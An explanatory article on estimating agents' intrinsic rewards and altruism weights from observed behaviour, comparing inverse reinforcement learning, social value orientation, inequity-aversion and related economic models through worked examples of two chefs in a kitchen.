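# Inferring altruism and intrinsic rewards from the behaviour of agents

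## Intrinsic reward, altruism weight and inference from behaviour

Inferring altruism from behaviour means using a record of agents' interactions to estimate what each agent wanted for itself and how much weight it gave to what the others wanted. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Economists and psychologists have long tried to measure concern for others, mostly with surveys and games played for small sums of money. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a related field of machine learning, studies how to infer an agent's goals from its actions. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) combine the two lines of work to estimate each agent's own goals and its concern for others from recordings of agents interacting over many steps.

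A chef in a restaurant kitchen passes a tomato to a colleague who needs it for his soup, and an observer wants to know why. Perhaps she cares whether he gets his soup made. Perhaps she just likes passing tomatoes and would hand one to a colleague who had no use for it. She may expect a favour later in the shift, or she may have meant to put the tomato in the fridge and passed it by mistake. The act looks the same in each case, but her reason for it affects what she would do next week with another colleague, or on this colleague's last day. Anyone who has to predict her behaviour therefore needs to know the reason.

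Designers of AI partners for people have to make such predictions. A kitchen robot that helps a chef must know what she wants for herself, which is hard to infer if she spends her shift blocking a colleague's pot. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment, some partners built from muddled estimates left the chef worse off as the partners' altruism setting increased. Automated vehicles must predict quickly whether the next driver will make room when they merge into traffic. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on motorway merging, cites work by Schwarting and colleagues that estimates human drivers' intentions from their social value orientation, which expresses concern for others as an angle between the weight on one's own payoff and the weight on the other's. Experimental economists want to know which preferences lead people to give money anonymously to strangers. Auditors of AI agents would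 like to distinguish an agent that gives weight to its users' interests from one that helps only when it benefits from helping. Villin and Dimitrakakis mention that their method could be used to diagnose misaligned agents.

### Behaviour, motive and fitness

"Altruism" has at least three senses, and the inference problem lives in the gap between two of them.

Behavioural altruism is defined by outcomes. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, define it as behaviour that benefits others at some loss to the agent, with no foreseeable way for the agent to recover that loss. Some researchers require only that somebody else benefit.

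In the motivational sense, altruism depends on the agent's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the standard philosophical version, in which an altruist has an ultimate desire for another's well-being, held for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

In the biological sense, an organism is altruistic if its behaviour lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, whether or not it intends to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile worker ants as the extreme case, because they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's.

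An act can easily be altruistic in one sense but not in another. A parent who wants her child to flourish for the child's own sake has an altruistic motive, yet helping the child typically raises her own fitness. Clavien and Chapuisat point to laboratory subjects who pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. This punishment is behaviourally altruistic, but the motive looks like revenge.

An observer of the kitchen sees behaviour and wants to infer the motive. Fitness plays no part. It is easy to slide from behaviour to motive without noticing. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that the economists Fehr and Fischbacher announce a behavioural definition and then discuss the altruists' motives on the same page. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly open by defining altruism as "any behavior that increases another person's welfare", and credit the psychologist Daniel Batson, whom Clavien and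 Chapuisat cite for the motivational definition. They then build a model in which altruism is a weight inside the agent's goals. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means that the quantity they estimate is a motive rather than a behaviour.

Clavien and Chapuisat distinguish two kinds of altruism in the motivational sense. Psychological altruism requires that no self-directed consideration caused the act. Preference altruism requires only a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself, whatever the reason for that preference. Someone who regularly gives to charity in the hope of entering Paradise has preference altruism but not psychological altruism. A weight on other people's rewards fits the preference notion, which, as Clavien and Chapuisat note, is easy to include in a utility function. So a confident estimate of that weight would not refute Thomas Hobbes,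 who held that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself", because the preference it measures could still have a selfish origin.

### The kitchen as a Markov game

To get a number, the observer needs a model of the kitchen. The state is everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next: where the two chefs stand, what each is holding, and what is in the pot. At each step, each chef takes an action, such as moving in one of four directions or interacting with whatever is in front of her. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, when the chef is holding a tomato and her colleague is across the counter, her policy might be to pass it with probability 0.7 and walk off with probability 0.3.

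The kitchen is a Markov game. The chefs act at the same time, and their joint action determines the next state, perhaps with some chance involved. For example, if one chef steps in front of the pot, the other's step towards it achieves nothing. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

Agents usually care less about later rewards, so the model multiplies a reward t steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a soup delivered ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a soup delivered immediately. The value of an action is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect after taking it.

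In the setting of Villin and Dimitrakakis the observer knows all of this except the rewards. They give each agent an intrinsic reward r, which is what it values for itself before any concern for others comes in, and an altruism weight λ. With two agents, agent 1 acts on the effective reward

$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2.$$

At λ = 0 the chef ignores her colleague's welfare. At λ = 1 she values his rewards as much as her own, and if both chefs have λ = 1 they have the same effective reward and form a team. At λ = −1 she would give up one unit of her own reward to take just over one unit from him. Two chefs with λ = −1 are playing a zero-sum game, because their effective rewards, $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$, sum to zero. λ can also fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and Villin and Dimitrakakis let it vary from −5 to 5 in their experiments. When a group (the set of agents observed acting together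 in one game) has more than two members, λ multiplies the average of the others' intrinsic rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use "intrinsic reward" for what remains of an agent's reward once concern for others is taken out. In most of reinforcement learning, the term usually means a curiosity bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the agent's total reward as the environment's "extrinsic" reward plus a scaled intrinsic bonus that draws the agent towards unseen parts of its world, and the textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a bonus that is high in novel states. Some work on social agents reverses Villin and Dimitrakakis's usage. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) and *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the environment's reward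 is extrinsic and the intrinsic part represents the social preference.

Suppose that passing the tomato lowers the chef's own intrinsic reward by 0.2, because she loses time on her own dish, and raises her colleague's by 1, with all later consequences counted and discounted. His gain comes some steps later, when he cooks or delivers. In this model an agent's intrinsic reward depends on the state and its own action, so merely receiving the tomato gives him no reward. The effective value to the chef of passing the tomato, relative to keeping it, is then −0.2 + λ, which is −1.2 at λ = −1, −0.2 at λ = 0 and 0.8 at λ = 1. A chef who never made mistakes would pass it whenever λ exceeded 0.2, so an observer who saw her pass it would learn only that λ is above 0.2.

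### Choice run backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) restates it as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if there is one.

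The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They took a single agent whose behaviour is optimal and asked which rewards are consistent with it. Write $a_1$ for the action the agent takes in each state, $P_a$ for the table of probabilities with which action a leads from one state to another, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

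$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed. The bracket in front of it compares where the observed and alternative actions lead. So the condition is that no one-step deviation, from any state, leads to states of higher value on average.

If R = 0 everywhere, every entry is zero and the condition holds. An agent that wants nothing is behaving optimally whatever it does, so "she wants nothing" explains any record of behaviour. Many less trivial rewards also satisfy the condition. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy as the central difficulty and handles it with a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one under which the alternatives to the observed behaviour would have been clearly worse, with a penalty on large rewards. Linear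 programming can find such a reward quickly, but it need not be the true one. If the purpose is to copy a skilled driver, a wrong reward that produces the right driving may be good enough. An observer who wants to know whether a chef cares about her colleague needs the correct reward.

The assumption of optimal behaviour also has to go, since people slip. The usual replacement is the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call a Boltzmann policy:

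$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value}).$$

Here β is the choice precision, which sets how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. With two options whose values differ by 1, the agent chooses at random when β = 0, picks the better option with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, when β = 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time when β = 5. The agent makes fewer "mistakes" as the difference in value grows, which seems roughly how people err. Ruiz-Serra and Harré give a more principled justification: among all the choice distributions with a given average value, this one has the most randomness, so it assumes the least beyond that average. β has meaning only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

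The logit rule gives the probability of an act under each explanation, so the observer can apply Bayes' rule even to a single act. She multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability that the explanation gives to what she saw, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using it to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward.

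Here is the calculation for the tomato, with β = 1, four explanations that start out equally likely, and either one pass or five passes in five similar situations. The extra explanation is that the chef doesn't care about her colleague but enjoys passing enough to turn her loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.8.

| Explanation | Value of passing over keeping | Probability of passing | Posterior after one pass | Posterior after five passes |
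|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to harm him (λ = −1) | −1.2 | 23% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Indifferent to him (λ = 0) | −0.2 | 45% | 22% | 6% |
| Cares equally (λ = 1) | 0.8 | 69% | 33% | 47% |
| Indifferent, likes passing (λ = 0) | 0.8 | 69% | 33% | 47% |

Five passes all but rule out malice and make plain indifference unlikely. But they can't distinguish the chef who cares from the chef who likes passing tomatoes, because both explanations give every observation the same probability. The observer's relative odds on these two explanations therefore stay the same however many passes she sees. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, so λ is not identifiable from this kind of data. To tell the two chefs apart, the observer needs a situation in which they would act differently.

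The value column raises a further difficulty, because the chef's own loss of −0.2 takes into account everything that happens afterwards, including anything her colleague does for her in return. If he tends to repay favours, she may lose nothing by passing, and an observer who overlooks this will overestimate how much she cares about him. Her values depend on his policy, and his depend on hers for the same reason.

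In the first of their two methods, Villin and Dimitrakakis deal with the circularity by assuming a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a set of policies, one per agent, in which each agent follows the logit rule given what the others are actually doing. Each chef chooses better actions more often but sometimes slips, and how good an action is depends on how the other chef actually behaves, slips included. As β grows, the slips vanish and the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its policy alone. The observer can then compute how both chefs would behave under any guess at the two intrinsic rewards and the two altruism weights, and compare the result with their recorded behaviour.

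That is a lot to assume about two people in a kitchen. Each must respond to the other's real habits and know the other's intrinsic reward, since otherwise λ would have no definite reward to multiply. Villin and Dimitrakakis think this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. They say they need the assumption because agents who were still learning each other's preferences would change their behaviour as they learned. A new chef who doesn't know that her colleague needs a tomato may put it in the fridge even if she cares about him a great deal.

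## Choosing a model of concern for others

A single weight λ is the simplest way to model concern for others, but some ordinary choices don't fit it. Suppose an experimenter offers the chef three ways to divide money with her colleague: (10, 0), (6, 6) and (5, 9), with her own payoff first. Assume for now that money is all either of them values. A selfish chef takes (10, 0). A chef with λ = 0.8 takes (5, 9), which is worth 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.2 to her, against 10.8 for (6, 6) and 10 for (10, 0). A chef who dislikes inequality may take (6, 6), but no value of λ makes that the best option. For (6, 6) to beat (10, 0), λ must be above 2/3, but (5, 9) beats (6, 6) whenever λ is above 1/3.

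### One weight for everyone

In 1966 Sawyer proposed an altruism scale based on the weight a person places on the welfare of others relative to her own. Villin and Dimitrakakis take λ from this scale and extend it to a group of n agents:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

If every λ is −1, each unit of an agent's intrinsic reward adds 1 to its own effective reward and subtracts 1/(n − 1) from each of the others', so the effective rewards sum to zero. If every λ is n − 1, each agent's effective reward is the sum of everybody's intrinsic rewards, and the group is a team. Three chefs therefore need λ = 2 to form a team. At λ = 1, a chef cares about her average colleague as much as herself, so she gives each of her two colleagues half the weight she gives herself.

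Because the formula averages over colleagues, the estimate of λ can change with the size of the group even when the chef's attitude stays the same. Suppose the chef gives every colleague a weight of 0.5, however many there are. An observer using the formula will estimate λ = 0.5 when the chef works with one colleague and λ = 2 when the chef works with four.

The model's main attraction is that one number covers hostility, indifference and help. But the observer still needs choices that reveal the number. A competitive chef with λ = −0.5 values the three divisions at 10, 3 and 0.5, so she takes (10, 0), exactly as a selfish chef does. A choice between (10, 8) and (9, 0) distinguishes them. The selfish chef takes (10, 8), while the competitive chef values it at 10 − 4 = 6 and takes (9, 0), giving up 1 so that her colleague gets 8 less. A chef with any λ below −1/8 would make the same choice.

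The idea that people act on transformed payoffs is older than its use in machine learning. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces it to interdependence theory in social psychology, which holds that players act on an "effective" payoff matrix that they construct by redistributing a game's payoffs according to their social preferences. Li and colleagues note that most work has concentrated on linear combinations of one's own and others' rewards. Much of this work aims to make artificial agents cooperate and can use any reward that achieves this, whereas an observer trying to infer altruism has to find the reward that the agents already have.

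### Two meanings of a social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is usually a weighted sum too, with an angle θ in place of λ:

$$U = \cos\theta \cdot r_{\text{self}} + \sin\theta \cdot r_{\text{other}}.$$

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) credits this geometric version to Griesinger and Livingston (1973). Dividing by cos θ gives the conversion

$$\lambda = \tan\theta.$$

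An angle of 0° represents selfishness, 45° corresponds to λ = 1, and about 39° corresponds to λ = 0.8. At −45°, λ is −1 and the person maximises her own outcome minus the other's, which UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* calls the competitive orientation. At 90° she cares only about the other person, which no finite λ can express.

The conversion works only for angles strictly between −90° and 90°. Beyond those limits, the weight on one's own payoff is negative. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* calls a person at 180° a perfect masochist, since she cares only about damaging herself. The tangent of 180° is zero, so the formula would give her the same λ as a selfish person. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) excludes these angles because it would be abnormal for a player to want to increase its own cost.

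The two forms can lead to different estimates even within the range where they rank outcomes identically. Dividing by cos θ makes the rewards larger, so the choice precision β must be smaller to keep the choice probabilities the same. An agent at 60° with β = 1 in the SVO form has λ = 1.73 and β = 0.5 in the λ form. An observer who sets β to 1 in both forms is comparing two different agents. The choice of form also affects the prior. A flat prior over angles from −90° to 90° puts half its probability on λ between −1 and 1, compared with a fifth for a flat prior over λ from −5 to 5.

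A more serious confusion arises because "SVO" also refers to a different formula. McKee and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced it for learning agents in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\bigr|, \qquad \theta(R) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, θ(R) is the angle of the division that actually occurred, and w sets the penalty for missing the target angle. With a target of 45° and a penalty of 0.2 per degree, the chef values (10, 0) at 1, (6, 6) at 6 and (5, 9) at about 1.8, so she takes the equal split. Under the weighted sum, a chef at 45° maximises the total and takes (5, 9). *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* likens its 45° agents to the inequity-averse agents of earlier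 research.

In the target-angle formula, the angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so (0.1, 0) and (1000, 0) oddly carry the same penalty. An observer also can't infer the target directly from the outcomes, because the agent wants reward for itself too. In the two games McKee and his colleagues studied, agents with higher targets tended to end up with divisions more favourable to others, but acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets would suggest.

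The target-angle formula also depends on where the payoffs' zero point is set. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced it with the weighted sum. In their game, Coins, a player earns 1 for any coin, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 from the other player. The payoffs to the player and the other player are therefore (1, 0) for a matching coin and (1, −2) for a mismatched one. In two of their three studies they added 2 to every payoff, giving (3, 2) and (3, 0). Under the weighted sum, the advantage of the matching coin is 2 sin θ in both versions. Under the target-angle formula with a target of 45°, the extra penalty for a mismatched coin, measured in degrees, falls from about 63 to 34, although the choice is essentially the same.

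There is some evidence that people recognise the weighted sum as concern for others. In all three studies, participants who played Coins rated agents trained at 45° as warmer than agents trained at 0°. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also uses the weighted sum, with the others' rewards averaged, and calls the result the "effective reward".

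### Aversion to inequality

To explain the chef who takes (6, 6), an observer needs a model in which the gap between payoffs matters. The standard one comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{b_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

Here x is a money payoff, α measures dislike of being behind and b measures dislike of being ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write b as β, which stands for choice precision elsewhere.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Someone who is ahead with b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At b = 1 she would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.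 They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind is willing to pay one dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

With both parameters at 0.5, the chef values the three divisions at 5, 6 and 3 and takes (6, 6).

The strongest evidence for this model comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People frequently reject low offers. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder with α = 0.5 rejects any share below a quarter. With a constant weight λ on the other player's payoff, only a spiteful responder would reject a positive share, and rejecting a fifth requires λ below −0.25. But people who reject low offers may well share when they are ahead, which inequity aversion allows and a negative λ does not, since a person with a negative λ would never give anything away.

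Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain why the competitive chef takes (9, 0) over (10, 8), because it doesn't allow b to be negative. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because they have virtually no impact on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments under study. An observer who wants to detect hostility needs a model that includes such people.

Applying the model to chefs in a kitchen instead of to money is harder still. To say who is ahead, the observer must compare the chefs' rewards on a common scale with a common zero. Money provides both, but intrinsic rewards inferred from behaviour don't, since adding a constant to all of one chef's rewards may leave her choices unchanged while moving her from behind to ahead. The weighted sum also needs a common scale, but it doesn't need a common zero.

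Anyone who uses inequity aversion in a Markov game must also decide over what period agents compare themselves. Suppose the chefs take turns, with payoffs of (10, 0) on one step and (0, 10) on the next. If the observer applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula at each step, with both parameters at 0.5 and no discounting, the first chef gets 5 and then −5, for a total of 0. Applied to the total payoffs, which are equal, the formula gives her 10. Under a constant weight, her total is 10 + 10λ either way. The target-angle formula also requires choosing a period, and McKee and his colleagues smoothed the observed rewards over time before applying it.

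### When the weight depends on who is ahead

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed a model that includes several of the others as special cases. For two people it is

$$U = (1-w)\cdot \text{own payoff} + w\cdot \text{other's payoff}.$$

The weight w is ρ when the person is ahead and σ when she is behind. If the other person has misbehaved, w falls by k (θ in their notation). The altruism weight in this model is λ = w/(1 − w), so it can change from one choice to the next.

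When nobody has misbehaved, different ranges of ρ and σ describe different kinds of people. Competitive people have σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 and like to do well relative to others. Difference-averse people have σ < 0 < ρ < 1. The two-person Fehr–Schmidt model describes people of this kind, with ρ = b and σ = −α. If α and b are both 0.5, λ is 1 when the chef is ahead and −1/3 when she is behind. People with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences have 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ > 0, so they always value gains to the other person, but less when that person is better off than they are.

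The table gives the value of each division to five chefs, and the one each would take.

| Chef | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | (5, 9) | Takes | (10, 8) | (9, 0) | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, λ = 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | (10, 0) | 10 | 9 | (10, 8) |
| Competitive, λ = −0.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | (10, 0) | 6 | 9 | (9, 0) |
| Altruistic, λ = 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 12.2 | (5, 9) | 16.4 | 9 | (10, 8) |
| Inequity-averse, α = b = 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | (6, 6) | 9 | 4.5 | (10, 8) |
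| Social welfare, ρ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | (6, 6) | 9 | 4.5 | (10, 8) |

The last two chefs make the same choices for different reasons. A choice between (6, 6) and (6, 9) would tell them apart. The inequity-averse chef would choose (6, 6), denying her colleague 3 more even though she gets 6 either way, while the other would choose (6, 9).

Charness and Rabin make this kind of complaint about earlier experiments. In the ultimatum game, a responder can destroy money to reduce inequality only when the proposer has just given her a reason to retaliate, so a rejection could come from either motive. They argue that in many of the games economists had studied, difference aversion predicted the same behaviour as reciprocity, and this behaviour was also the only possible departure from self-interest. In their own experiments, about half of the subjects made cheap sacrifices that increased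 inequality, which difference aversion can't explain. They concede that social-welfare preferences can't explain rejected ultimatum offers unless reciprocity is added, and that their data don't conclusively disprove the rival models.

Their model is a sensible starting point for choices with known payoffs, because the observer can fit ρ and σ separately and see whether they are equal. The single λ is easier to defend for a kitchen with unknown intrinsic rewards, where the observer may be unable to tell who is ahead. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a richer model that combines an SVO term with a fairness preference. But each added motive gives the observer another way to explain the same act, so a richer model requires more varied data.

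### Caring about intrinsic or effective rewards

In all the formulas so far, the chef cares about what her colleague gets for himself. But he may care about her too, and she might want him to have what he wants all things considered. She would then put weight on his effective reward instead of his intrinsic one:

$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda_1 R_2, \qquad R_2 = r_2 + \lambda_2 R_1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

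$$R_1 = \frac{r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2}{1 - \lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

The numerator is the familiar effective reward. As long as λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the denominator is positive, so the chef ranks outcomes as before. This holds even if her colleague is spiteful and she cares about satisfying his spite.

The denominator does affect how sharply she appears to choose. If both chefs have λ = 0.8, the denominator is 0.36, which multiplies her rewards by 2.8. The multiplying factor is 1 with a selfish partner and 0.6 with a partner at λ = −0.8. Under the logit rule, an observer who assumes that she cares about intrinsic rewards would conclude that her choice precision changes with her partner.

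With three agents, even the ranking can change. Suppose the chef has λ = 0.8 and works with an altruist at λ = 1 and a selfish colleague at λ = 0. If she cares about intrinsic rewards, each colleague gets a weight of 0.4 relative to her own. If she cares about effective rewards, the altruist still gets 0.4. The selfish colleague gets 0.6 because feeding him also pleases the altruist, so to an observer she appears to favour him.

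Villin and Dimitrakakis use intrinsic rewards, which have a practical advantage over the effective version. If both chefs have λ = 1, the denominator is zero and the effective version is undefined, whereas the intrinsic version makes them a team. If both have λ = 2, the denominator is −3 and the formula makes each chef work against her own interests. The effective version therefore can't cover strong altruism on both sides, or strong hostility on both sides, since two large negative weights also have a product above 1.

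### What a wrong model does to the estimate

Suppose the chef is inequity-averse and takes (6, 6) every time, and the observer fits a constant λ with β = 1. The best fit is λ ≈ 0.63, which suggests substantial altruism, but under that estimate she would take (6, 6) only 21% of the time. If the observer fits β as well, β falls towards zero, so the model treats her choices as almost random even though they are perfectly consistent. The predicted share of (6, 6) choices never rises above about 35%.

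The observer can at least tell from the poor fit that something is wrong. She loses that warning when she must also estimate intrinsic rewards, because she can then credit the chef with a special liking for (6, 6). If that liking adds a bonus of more than 4, it explains every choice with λ = 0. The mistake appears only when the options change. When the chef chooses between (10, 0) and (7, 7), the observer expects (10, 0), but the chef takes (7, 7). Her prediction fails because she applied the bonus only to (6, 6).

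The estimate can also depend on which situations the observer recorded. The same inequity-averse chef acts as if λ were 1 when she is ahead and −1/3 when she is behind. An observer who sees her only when she is ahead will conclude that she is generous, while one who sees her only when she is behind will conclude that she is mildly spiteful.

### Partners and history

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent's λ is the same whoever it works with. They want λ to capture a general social tendency, and say that the assumption can be relaxed. The assumption is clearly false for many people, who do more for friends than for strangers. But giving each agent a separate weight for every partner raises the number of weights for m agents from m to m(m − 1), or from 5 to 20 for five chefs. The observer also learns less from watching one agent in several groups, because the agent no longer has the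 same λ in each.

A similar problem arises when the chef's concern for her colleague depends on the colleague's past behaviour. Suppose that, in Charness and Rabin's model, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and that bad behaviour by the colleague lowers both by k = 0.4. The chef normally picks (5, 9), but after her colleague has behaved badly, ρ is 0.1 and σ is −0.1, and she picks (10, 0). If the record contains equal numbers of both situations and the observer ignores the difference, the observer will estimate λ at about 0.54 with β = 1. This estimate implies that the chef is nearly indifferent between (10, 0) and (5, 9), when she has a clear preference in each situation.

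Such a change in λ is different from acting strategically. *Why social preferences matter* uses "reciprocity" only for responses to friendly or hostile acts when the responder can expect no material gain. A chef who withholds tomatoes to teach her colleague a lesson may have the same λ throughout. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their model partly because Rabin's earlier model of intentions required more difficult mathematics and covered only two-person games in which both players choose once. That excluded the markets and group games they wanted to study.

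The observer should let λ vary if a chef facing the same options and consequences chooses differently with different partners or after different events. She doesn't need a new weight for every case. She could use one weight for friends and another for strangers, or record in the state whether the colleague has recently blocked the chef's pot and let λ depend on that record.

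## Estimating altruism from choices with known payoffs

λ is easiest to estimate when the observer knows what each option pays each person. Economists create this situation with the dictator game, in which one player divides money between herself and a passive recipient (researchers now give the same game to language models). Because the recipient can't respond, the player has nothing to gain from the recipient's goodwill, and the observer doesn't need to work out the recipient's policy before valuing the player's choice. Even so, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out that people can choose the same allocation out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference.

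### What one choice leaves open

Suppose the chef can pay a cost c to give her colleague a benefit b, both in dollars. She may also have a private liking w for the act itself, which covers the warm glow of giving and any pleasure in being seen to give. The log-odds of helping are the natural logarithm of the probability that she helps divided by the probability that she doesn't. Under the logit rule they are

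$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(w - c + \lambda b).$$

Suppose β = 1, c = 1 and b = 2, and she helps 73% of the time. That corresponds to log-odds of 1, so w + 2λ = 2. This fits a chef with w = 2 and λ = 0, who doesn't care about her colleague. It also fits (w, λ) = (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). It even fits (4, −1), a chef who would like to see him worse off but enjoys helping so much that she does it anyway. As with the tomatoes, watching her make the same choice again wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

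Suppose a second colleague would gain 4 from the same help. The chef gives him the same weight as the first and helps him 88% of the time. The log-odds of helping are 2, so w + 4λ = 3. Subtracting the first equation leaves 2λ = 1, so λ = 0.5 and w = 1. An observer who left w out of the model would estimate λ at 1 from the first colleague and 0.75 from the second.

This assumed β = 1. An observer who doesn't know β can't determine λ. She knows that an extra benefit of 2 raised the log-odds by 1, so βλ = 0.5, but the chef might have λ = 0.5 and β = 1, or she might care half as much and choose twice as reliably, with λ = 0.25 and β = 2. The observer still gets w = 1, but only because the chef's liking for the act exactly cancels its cost in this example.

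The observer can tell these apart by changing the chef's loss from helping. If she raises it to 2 and keeps b at 4, the log-odds become 2 − β. A chef who now helps 73% of the time has β = 1 and λ = 0.5, while one who helps half the time has β = 2 and λ = 0.25.

With more data, the observer can run a logistic regression of helping on cost and benefit. The coefficient on cost is −β, the coefficient on benefit is βλ and the constant is βw. Dividing the benefit coefficient by the size of the cost coefficient gives λ.

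The percentages above are exact, but percentages observed in practice have sampling error. If the observer sees 100 choices in each of the three situations and the true β is 1, the standard error of λ is about 0.16, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. With ten choices in each situation, the standard error is about 0.5, and she could hardly tell this chef from one who isn't altruistic.

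### The need for a common unit

So far the observer has known b, but in a real kitchen she would have to infer it from the colleague's own choices. His choices may show that he values a tomato twice as much as an onion, but they can't show how much he values a tomato in the chef's units. As before, halving his rewards and doubling his β leaves her predictions about him unchanged. If she also doubles λ, then λb stays the same, and so do her predictions about the chef. In the example above, benefits of 1 and 2 with λ = 1 fit exactly as well as benefits of 2 and 4 with λ = 0.5, and more behaviour of the same kind wouldn't help her tell them apart. The size of λ is meaningful only once she has chosen a common unit for the two people's rewards.

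Payoffs are usually measured in money. λ = 0.5 then means that the chef would pay up to 50 cents for her colleague to get a dollar. This measures her willingness to pay, which can differ from the weight she gives his well-being relative to her own. If he is much poorer and a dollar benefits him four times as much as her, the same willingness to pay implies a weight of only 0.125 on his well-being.

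Another option is to rescale each person's rewards so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. This makes λ depend on which outcomes are on offer. Suppose the chef can earn up to 10 dollars and her colleague up to 20, and that λ = 0.5 when rewards are measured in dollars. After rescaling, λ = 1. If the experimenter then cuts the colleague's maximum to 10 dollars, the rescaled λ falls to 0.5, although the chef's attitude hasn't changed.

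Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people routinely make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. The chef may well judge what a tomato means to her colleague in this way, but the observer sees only her choices, which depend on the product of how much she thinks he gains and how much she cares about him.

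The sign of λ and the predictions stay the same under any change of unit. Whether "she cares about him as much as about herself" depends on the unit, so an observer who claims this has to name the unit.

### Varying the price of giving

When the payoffs are in money, the observer can vary the price of giving, check that the choices are consistent, fit a model and report how uncertain the estimates are. Varying the price matters because the ordinary dictator game, which divides a fixed sum, always has a price of 1. Stanley and colleagues note that giving in that game also reduces the gap between the two payoffs until they are equal, so the observer can't separate altruism from dislike of inequality.

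In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient. In one problem, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she kept it and 2 points to the recipient if she passed it. Each point was worth 10 cents. The price of giving, meaning the points a student gave up for each point the recipient gained, ranged from a third to 3 over eight problems. A final group of 34 students also faced prices of a quarter and 4. At a price of 1, students gave away 23% of the money on average. When they had 40 tokens, they passed 20% of them at a price of 3 and 32% at a price of a third.

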